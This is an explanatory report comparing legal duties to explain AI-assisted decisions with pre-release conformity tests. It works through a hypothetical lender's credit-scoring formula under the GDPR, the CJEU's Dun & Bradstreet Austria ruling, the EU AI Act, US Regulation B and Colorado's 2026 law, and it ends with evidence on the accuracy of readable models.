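# Explanation Requirements and Pre-Release Conformity Tests as Ways to Hold AI Decisions to Account

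## Two duties and what each is meant to achieve

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Legislators have two main ways to make someone answer for those decisions. An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell someone the reasons for a particular output or decision. A conformity test checks, before release, whether a system or its outputs meet conditions fixed in advance. The European Union uses both in its AI Act, which applies in part and, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), takes full effect in 2028. Its data protection law, the GDPR, is also relevant to explanation.

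The two duties usually fall on different organisations. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, normally has to ensure that it passes the conformity test. The deployer, which uses the system to make or support decisions, normally has to explain the decision to the person it concerns (the affected person). A bank that builds and uses its own scoring system is both provider and deployer.

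### A lender and a refused applicant

Take a lender that scores each applicant with a formula:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 2 × debt ratio − 30 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros and the debt ratio in per cent. The lender approves anyone who scores 400 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment scores 300 + 160 − 90 − 30 = 340, so the lender refuses her.

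Under an explanation duty the lender owes this applicant an account of her 340. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A general account of how the system works does not count. To be useful, they argue, the explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

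- What were the main factors? Her income added 160 points, her debt ratio took off 90 and the missed payment took off 30.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? An income of 55 would have brought her to exactly 400. A clean payment record alone would have left her at 370, still a refusal.
- Why did two similar cases come out differently? An applicant with the same income and the same single missed payment, but a debt ratio of 15, scores 400 and gets the loan.

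The lender need not publish its formula to answer them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues separate explanation from transparency: an investigator can vary one input at a time, watch the result and learn which inputs mattered without seeing the inside. They think this eases the worry about trade secrets. (It eases it less for simple systems. Anyone who could see the scores for four well-chosen applicants could work out this lender's whole formula.)

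A conformity test requires the lender to act before the first application arrives. The rule would contain a release condition, meaning a stated property that the system must meet before use, with a measure and a limit, called the pass mark. In an invented example, the lender runs the formula over old loans whose outcome it knows, and no more than 4 in 100 of the borrowers it would approve may have defaulted. The pass mark is the 4 in 100. The 400 is a mark for applicants, which the lender can set where it likes so long as the system passes. Our refused applicant has no part in the test, which was over before she applied, and she can't learn from a pass whether someone typed in her debt ratio correctly.

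### What a test can examine

A rule that only requires "testing" doesn't specify what to examine. The tester could review the development process, checking whether the provider looked for errors in its loan records, wrote down why applicants lose 30 points for a missed payment, and had someone review that figure when it changed. The tester could also measure the system's average behaviour, such as the default rate just described or the refusal rates for women and men. A third option is an output check, a fixed condition that every output must satisfy before it takes effect. For example, the lender's software might hold back any refusal when the debt ratio on file is missing or negative, and send the case to a clerk.

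European product law has long offered a similar range of options. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) describes the procedures a legislator can choose from. In some, an outside body assesses the manufacturer's quality system. In others, it examines the technical design or a representative specimen, or the manufacturer has to arrange tests on each product. The Commission regards all of these procedures as leading to the same level of conformity.

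Testing a specimen seems reasonable for kettles, since a kettle that matches the approved specimen will boil water as the specimen did. It works less well for AI decisions, because the "individual product" in this scheme would be a copy of the scoring system. Even testing every copy would not test each loan decision, and any new applicant may have a combination of inputs that no tester tried.

Software engineers do have ways to check individual outputs. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes assertions, which are statements in the code that halt the program when a condition fails, and invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. Engineers can sometimes prove an invariant beforehand. But Kroll and colleagues also point out that some properties, such as nondiscrimination, show up only across individuals. Each of the lender's refusals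 could pass every output check even if one group is refused far more often. A test of averages can miss faults in individual decisions, and a review of the process can find good practices even when the formula is bad.

### Auditing, contesting and preventing harm

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) advises policymakers who write explanation into a requirement to describe its objective clearly. The same advice holds for tests. Three objectives matter here:

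- Auditing: an outsider establishes how the system behaves.
- Contesting: an affected person gets a wrong decision changed.
- Preventing harm: someone stops a bad decision, or a bad system, before it hurts anyone.

These aims require different things, even in the lender's small case. An auditor wants thousands of scores and hardly cares about any one of them, while the applicant cares about their own. Whoever wants to prevent harm has to act before the refusal goes out, when there is not yet a decision to explain or an applicant to complain about it.

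Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that an explanation is not enough for someone to contest a decision, because it gives the reasons for the decision, while a challenge depends on whether the decision was correct. Stewart's example is also a refused borrower. The lender tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debt-to-income ratio is high. To challenge the refusal, she would still have to verify that the lender assessed her data accurately, test whether changes would alter the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

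Two of those three things, the effect of changing a factor and the comparison with a similar case, are close to what Doshi-Velez and colleagues want an explanation to provide. What the explanation duty achieves therefore depends a good deal on which questions the deployer must answer. A bare list of factors, the least informative answer permitted, leaves the applicant in about the same position as Stewart's borrower. Kroll and colleagues add that a person who knows the rule can still wonder whether anyone applied it in her case, so disclosing a rule is no substitute for reviewing the particular decision. They combine the two duties by proposing that engineers should build and check the system beforehand so that a later reviewer has the evidence to work with.

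Explanation also has a use outside all three purposes. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a blog essay in favour of the right, argues that it helps people plan. People who know what counts towards a mortgage can prepare for one, even if every past decision was fair. This is a decent reason to explain decisions, but it has little to do with holding anyone to account.

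### Explanation, statistics and proof

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with statistical evidence, which measures a system's overall performance, and theoretical guarantees, which prove that a system has some property. The table gives their view of which problems suit each tool, except for the lender's column, which was added for this report.

| Tool | Suits | Does not suit | For the lender |
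|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | Problems where both problem and solution can take a fully formal statement | Anything that resists formal statement, which is most cases | Proof that a higher income never lowers a score |
| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that one can define completely, under strict liability; problems where one can wait for some bad outcomes and measure them | Objectives that nobody can fully define in advance | Default rate among approved borrowers |
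| Explanation | Incompletely specified problems, with unclear objectives and possibly wrong inputs | Low stakes; factors nobody recorded; a heavy cost in accuracy | The reasons for the 340 |

The last entry under "does not suit" comes from their text rather than their summary. The summary lists explanation as a poor fit where "other forms of accountability are not possible", which looks like a slip, since that is when one would fall back on explanation.

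Guarantees are the best of the three where they exist. People trust encryption because of proofs, without asking for reasons or error rates. The lender can prove a few things about its formula. For example, a higher income cannot lower anyone's score if the other inputs stay the same, because the weight on income is positive. But the lender cannot prove that people who score 400 repay their loans, because repayment depends on much that is not in the formula.

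Statistical evidence is used far more in practice, and a conformity test of average behaviour is one example. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think it is sometimes the only evidence available, since subtle discrimination may appear only in aggregate. For example, a loan system might approve more men than women when other factors are equal. They write that such evidence cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision.

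Suppose the lender refused 1,000 people last year and 100 of them would have repaid, so 10 per cent of refusals were mistakes. That figure is a reason to examine the formula closely, but it gives the applicant at 340 the same odds as the other 999 and cannot show whether she is one of the 100. The lender would struggle even to find the 100, because it never sees refused applicants repay. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain that more data of the same kind would not settle her case, because a person can resemble the people in the data on every recorded feature and still differ in something that nobody recorded. If this applicant missed her payment because a bank transfer failed, the formula's success with thousands of other borrowers does not show that the missed payment should count against her.

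Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in US disputes over jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain itself. Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury pays regardless of fault, so no explanation is needed.

In 2017 they recommended only that AI systems give the explanations that the law already asks of humans. They thought a slightly less accurate but explainable lending system might be worth having because the public could verify that it did not discriminate. They also conceded that they had little data on what explanations cost.

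### The case for putting validation first

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators have relied too heavily on explanation and should make validation central to regulation. They use "validation" to mean ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They object to explanations partly because many are unreliable or misleading, and because users may trust a system more when it gives an explanation, even if its recommendation is wrong. Making a deep-learning system explainable can also reduce its accuracy, delay its release or be too expensive. Validation examines results, so testers can apply it to a system even when nobody can interpret how it works.

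This is a wider idea than a conformity test. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want validation both before and after deployment, with independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems and liability rules that make developers bear the cost of failures. Their longer article, *The Social Cost of Artificial Knowledge* (2025), divides validation into empirical (statistical accuracy), normative (agreement with social and ethical norms) and functional (performance in the particular context). They sort systems into four kinds:

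| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid-explainable: reliable and readable, but often limited to simple models or low stakes | Valid-opaque: reliable, though nobody can follow the reasoning; many deep-learning systems |
| Not valid | Pre-valid explainable: readable but provisional; fit for trials under supervision | Non-valid opaque: unreliable and unreadable; perhaps fit only for prohibition |

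The lender's formula is about as explainable as a system can be, but it counts as pre-valid until somebody tests it against actual repayments. That label is a little generous because it implies that the formula will prove valid. If missed payments turned out to have no connection with default, the formula would be clear but wrong, and the table has no separate category for such a system. If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts defaults better and passes its test, the system becomes valid-opaque. A refused applicant may then learn little more than that the system works well on the whole.

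Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel warn that the emphasis on validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity", and argue that developers should have to invest in explainability where its costs are reasonable and its benefits significant. But they give no figures for those costs, and a developer who would rather not explain has an incentive to call them unreasonable. One of their own examples also shows a risk of relying too much on testing. A flawed credit-scoring system may penalise certain groups because of biased data, and they say that nobody can identify or challenge the source of the bias without explainability.

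In a similar debate in medicine, some critics of explainable AI hold that clinical trials are the proper way to judge a tool and that reasons are secondary. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call this a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that the need for explanation is a separate question that depends on the use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications may need one if doctors are to weigh the reasons behind the risk. They add that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

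Mukundan and colleagues would first ask both camps what exactly the system is valid for. Even if a score predicts default accurately, it doesn't follow that a low scorer is careless with money, and neither disclosing the computation nor passing a test on one metric would establish that.

The Cardiff essay takes the strictest position, arguing that nobody should use a system where the stakes are high if its decisions really cannot be explained. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would accept an opaque diagnostic tool whose results have proved trustworthy. Their position seems better for a patient, who mainly wants the right diagnosis. It is harder to accept for the applicant at 340, who believes the lender has made a mistake about her and cannot use the system's average performance to show it.

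## What the law requires to be explained

Laws differ in the explanation they require, so the applicant at 340 could get a worked account of her score under one and two short phrases under another. The four laws that matter most for a case like hers are the European GDPR and AI Act, the US federal rule on credit decisions (Regulation B), and a Colorado statute that takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Who owes it, and to whom | What triggers it | What the person gets | Status in December 2026 |
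|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation that decides how to use personal data, to the person the data is about | A request about a decision that software alone made, with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since August 2026; present effect uncertain |
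| Regulation B (US) | The creditor, to the applicant | A refusal of credit or other adverse action, however the creditor reached it | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | The deployer, to the consumer | An adverse outcome in an important decision that an automated tool materially influenced | The tool's role in the decision, and a chance of human review | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

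### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right against decisions made "solely" by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so our lender's refusal is a clear case.

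A controller may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene.

Explanation is missing from that list. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a right by itself. The binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which entitles anyone who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that the controller must provide without being asked.

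Lawyers disagreed for years about what this required. On the narrow reading, the legislators had left explanation out of Article 22 on purpose, and "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system, identical for every applicant. Article 13 gave this reading some support because it requires controllers to inform people when collecting their data, before there is a decision to explain. On the broad reading, information was "meaningful" only if it was useful for something, most obviously contesting the decision. Our applicant would get a statement that the lender considers income, debt ratio and missed payments under the narrow reading, and an explanation of the 340 under the broad one.

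The parties also disputed who had made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders and other businesses, argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was worried that otherwise the lender could not explain a score it had bought, and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to do so. So if our lender bought the 340 from an agency and refused everyone below 400, the agency would owe the applicant the explanation. The ruling may well not apply if the lender treats the score as one consideration among ten.

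### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The dispute over the right itself lasted until the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025. A mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month phone contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The Austrian court found that she could not tell from this how the company had reached its prediction about her.

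Winning got her nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again. This time the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
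- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court had a particular reason to care about checking, because it saw clear signs that the information CK had received was false. The score and other details the company disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. If so, CK had an explanation of a score that nobody had used against her, and making it clearer or more detailed would not have helped.

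The court put its questions to the CJEU in 2022, and the judgment came on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory. The CJEU chose the broad reading, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The Court reasoned that people need this information mainly to use their rights under Article 22 to state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly.

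The Court held that a controller cannot comply by just sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This is a problem for the expert's list, whose main item was the formula. The Court also quoted official guidelines under which a controller need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. But a system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

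(Our lender's formula is not complex. It fits on one line, and a lender that sent it with the applicant's own figures worked through would probably satisfy the Court. Sending the bare line would be riskier.)

#### Varying the data

The Court did suggest that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Our applicant would learn that either an income of 55 or a debt ratio of 15 would have got her the loan.

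A controller should be careful about treating this as a safe harbour. The Court wrote that the national court "could" accept such an explanation, so another judge might want more in another case. The Court also didn't say which variations the controller has to report. The lender could tell the applicant about the income of 55, which she may be unable to reach, and leave out the debt ratio, which she might be able to lower or want to dispute.

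#### Checking the explanation

The Court's ruling gives CK several ways to verify what the controller tells her. She can use the general right of access, also in Article 15, to check whether her personal data are correct. If Dun & Bradstreet withheld the profile it actually produced for the mobile operator, she can demand that too. The company must also explain how it reached that profile, including why it differed from the score it had shown her.

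The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores or give CK any other way to check for herself that an explanation matches what the software did. CK had an unusually strong clue, because she was refused a tiny contract even though her papers described her as a good risk. Most people who receive a wrong but plausible explanation will have no such clue.

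#### Trade secrets

A controller that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests have to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. It also repeated the GDPR's statement that concern for secrets should not lead to withholding all information.

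Counterfactual explanations don't state the formula, but with a system as simple as our lender's they can reveal it, just as a few well-chosen scores can. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that she scored 340, needed 400 and would have passed with an income of 55. Another 15 units of income would have made up the 60 points she lacked, so each unit is worth 4 points. The same calculation with the debt ratio of 15 gives her 2 points per percentage point. If she also learns that she would have scored 370 with a clean record, she knows that a missed payment takes off 30 points, and can work back to the starting value of 300. She now has the whole formula, provided she guesses that it is a plain sum. A lender could avoid this by giving only the changes and withholding the scores, though its explanation would then be a little less useful.

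### The proposed change to Article 22

The controller's firm duty to explain the logic of a decision depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. If a clerk weighs each file and sometimes overrules the software, the decision is not solely automated and the duty does not apply. After *SCHUFA*, having a clerk who nearly always follows the score may not be enough to avoid the duty, at least when the score comes from outside the organisation.

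The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February working draft for the member states, describes two changes in a recital. First, the law would state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them, as Article 22 does now. Second, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The second change would help our lender, since any clerk can do its arithmetic. The recital covers when a controller may automate decisions and does not change the duty to explain them.

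The member states seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that the amendment to the structure of Article 22 appears to be gone from the draft, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls the proposal "no longer present". But that was a first draft, and the Council agreed its final negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council now enters trilogue, the three-way negotiation with the Parliament and the Commission. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the tracking site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until an agreed text becomes law, Article 22 remains in force as it was, as interpreted by the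 CJEU.

The February draft would also affect the right of access, which CK used to get her explanation. A controller could charge for an access request, or refuse it, if it could show that the person had an abusive intention. The Council of the EU gives the example of someone who tries to provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation. A borrower who wants to know why they were refused is doing something very different, but a controller that didn't want to answer could now allege abuse.

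### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers many of the decisions that the word "solely" excludes. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it still applies when a clerk makes the final decision with the score on her screen. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and education, but the article excludes systems listed under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects for the person or a similarly significant effect on them, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the official text.

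The duty to explain falls on the deployer even when it bought the system from somebody else. Under *SCHUFA*, the agency that computed the score has to explain it, because the lender can't. The lender can still describe the role the score played. For example, it can say that it refuses applicants who score below 400 unless a clerk finds an error in the file, and that the clerk found none. But a lender that doesn't know how the agency weighs a missed payment would need the agency's help to explain the main elements of the decision.

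Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR provides that right for fully automated refusals. Article 86 therefore adds most where a human makes the decision with advice from an AI system.

Our lender might also deny that it has an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It is hard to say the software infers anything if the lender's staff chose the 4, the 2 and the 30, but the lender's argument is weaker if a program learned those weights from old loans. The GDPR doesn't raise this problem, because a decision can be solely automated however simple the software is.

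#### Does it apply yet?

The Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless Article 113 sets another date, and it sets none for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page on a site that reproduces the Act, accordingly gives August 2026 as the starting date. But Article 86 only covers high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk is Article 6(2), in Chapter III, Section 1. In July 2026 the EU postponed that section to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, along with the requirements that high-risk systems must meet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the right in Article 86 now applies, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not yet.

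A refused applicant could argue that this doesn't matter because Annex III is public and includes credit scoring, and Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III". The lender would reply that no system is high-risk until Article 6(2) applies, so she cannot yet invoke Article 86.

Article 111(2) helps the lender. In its amended form, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Deployers count as operators. Every scoring system in use today went into service before December 2027. Read literally, then, the article frees private lenders from Article 86 for now, and a lender that never redesigns its system might not owe an explanation under it after 2027 either. (For systems meant for public authorities there is a final deadline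 of 2 August 2030.)

Even this reading has a problem, because Chapter III has no single date of application. Section 4 has applied since August 2025, and Section 5 has applied since August 2026 because Article 113 makes no exception for it. The drafters presumably meant the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3, but they didn't specify those sections.

Official statements do not clear this up. The European Commission page reproduces Article 86 without a starting date. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the high-risk rules in December 2027 among the next steps but does not list Article 86. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems confirm the new dates. Those dates establish when the high-risk category begins, but not what Article 86 does in the meantime.

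The CJEU has received questions about the article anyway, in two Bulgarian cases. In one, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees entitled him to an explanation under Article 86. It is hard to see which entry in Annex III a phone bill would come under. The Sofia court made the reference in November 2024, and Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts 17 questions in it. The same court sent a second reference in the dispute, which the CJEU rejected in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information (CJEU's *YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

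The other case, C-245/25, raises a better question. According to EU Law Radar, the national court asks whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if an expert has verified the system's outcome using professional skill and experience. If so, a deployer could have an expert check the outcome instead of explaining it, and the affected person would have to take the expert's word. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can succeed on Article 86, at least not yet, and sees structural problems in both besides the timing.

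The uncertainty has little practical effect on a lender whose software rejects applicants by itself, because the GDPR already requires that lender to explain the decision. It matters more to a bank or employer that keeps a human in the decision and has assumed that it therefore doesn't have to explain it.

### Regulation B and the principal reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whether a person or a machine made the credit decision. When a creditor takes adverse action against an applicant, such as refusing a loan, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The stated reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

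Our applicant's notice might read "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent credit obligations". She would not learn that a clean payment record alone would still have left her 30 points short, or that a debt ratio of 15 would have been enough. This is much less information than the CJEU described. But she would receive the notice as a routine part of the refusal, without having to know that a data protection law exists or spend five years in court as CK did.

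Creditors often use a sample form, which lists 23 reasons for refusal and one open-ended entry, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Our lender's three inputs fit such a list well. If a model uses hundreds of details about how people shop, the reason for a refusal may not be on the list, and the model's owner may be tempted to tick the closest one.

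In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said that creditors may not rely on the checklist of sample reasons when those reasons do not accurately or specifically identify why they refused credit. An earlier circular, 2022-03, dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Latest CFPB Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* (2023) summarises the guidance on opaque models as barring a creditor from using a "black box" that prevents the creditor from accurately identifying its specific reasons. On that view, a duty to explain limits which systems a lender may use.

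The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars, among 67 guidance documents going back to 2011, with effect from 12 May 2025. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The acting director gave general reasons: the Bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back its enforcement, and guidance is not binding anyway. The acting director also wrote that the Bureau's guidance had in many instances departed from the text of the statutes, and criticised a 2023 advisory opinion on consumers' requests for account information as an example, but did not single out either circular.

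The statute and the regulation still require specific principal reasons, and a lender whose model cannot supply them has the same legal problem as before. The CFPB is now less likely to pursue that lender, though it notes that other federal agencies and the states share much of its enforcement work. A borrower who argues that ticking a vague box breaks the law can also no longer cite a current CFPB document that says so.

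### Colorado's new duty

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, but on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the new bill, called the 2024 version "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

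Colorado's replacement law removes the duties that applied before a decision was made. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that it replaces the old law's risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination with disclosure requirements, so the law now relies mainly on what deployers tell people. The old duties were not quite conformity tests, since they had no fixed pass mark, but they did require deployers to check for possible harm before it occurred.

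The new duty covers any automated tool that a deployer uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. DLA Piper (2026) lists the areas covered as education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the tool's role and offer meaningful human review. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, from the aggregator Particle News, adds that the explanation must be in plain language and arrive within 30 days. It also says that people can ask for corrections where this is commercially reasonable.

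"Materially influence" is a lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely", so involving a clerk in the decision will not exempt a Colorado lender from the duty to explain it. But the required explanation may be less informative. A lender could describe the tool's role by writing that its scoring system recommended refusal, which would be accurate but tell our applicant almost nothing. For credit, she would still get the principal reasons under Regulation B, but a refused tenant or student may have no similar right to fall back on. How much they learn will depend largely on the rules that the state's attorney general must issue on the format and content of certain notices.

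## Producing an explanation of a single output

Whichever law applies, the lender has to get from the number 340 to a letter that the applicant can use. This takes five steps:

1. Record her inputs and the version of the model at the moment of the decision. If the lender later cuts the penalty for a missed payment from 30 points to 20, rerunning her file gives 350, a score that nobody used to refuse her.
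2. Choose the question to answer, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result.
3. Choose a method that can answer that question for this kind of model.
4. Choose the reference case, meaning the applicant or group with whom the explanation compares her.
5. Put the result into words.

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, distinguish producing explainable information from explaining it to someone. They compare a full technical record to footage from a camera outside a bank. The camera films thousands of people clearly, but an investigator wants the three seconds in which the suspect walked past, and nobody could have picked out those seconds in advance. Similarly, a lender that sends every applicant the same forty-page printout has explained very little, even though the printout records a lot.

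### Models simple enough to read

The third step is easy for our lender because anyone can follow the formula, so the calculation serves as the explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts readable models like this one with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the output. A readable model gives an exact account of its own logic, while a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may be wrong.

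A readable model can be more flexible than our lender's. An additive model still adds up the contribution of each input, but it replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so a second missed payment could count against an applicant more than the first. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves from many small decision trees. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as an extra penalty for having both a high debt ratio and a missed payment. The score is still a sum, so the lender can itemise it for any applicant.

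Readability is a matter of degree, though. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and pair terms of an EBM are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. This may not bother the applicant, who gets one number from each curve, but it is a bigger problem for a reviewer who has to decide whether a debt ratio of 45 should count against an applicant more than one of 47.

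### Do readable models lose accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of readable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model, and that lenders and hospitals give up little by using readable models instead. Rudin and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data (rows and columns, like loan files), and that very simple models do surprisingly well. They reject the supposed choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate readable model. For example, a choice between an accurate robot surgeon and a clumsier human leaves out the option of building a robot that uses a readable model.

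The usual reply is that complex models make better use of large amounts of data. A plain additive model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. In Koike's tests on bicycle rentals, the EBM's error was 99.8 without pair terms and 49.4 with them. But in Koike's tests on a diabetes dataset, the pair terms hardly mattered. An ordinary linear model reached an AUC of 0.825, and the EBM with pair terms reached 0.831. For a lender, AUC would be the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid.

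Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that additive and linear models performed modestly worse than opaque ones across 13 real datasets. Four kinds of opaque model averaged an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one.

The loss looks larger when compared with the newest systems. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets, several of them about credit. One of its measures is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. The later figures come from *TabAbax*, a technical report published in November 2026.

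| Method | Readable? | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| EBM | Yes, with effort | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Lowest figure on the leaderboard | No | 6.4% | 3.3% |

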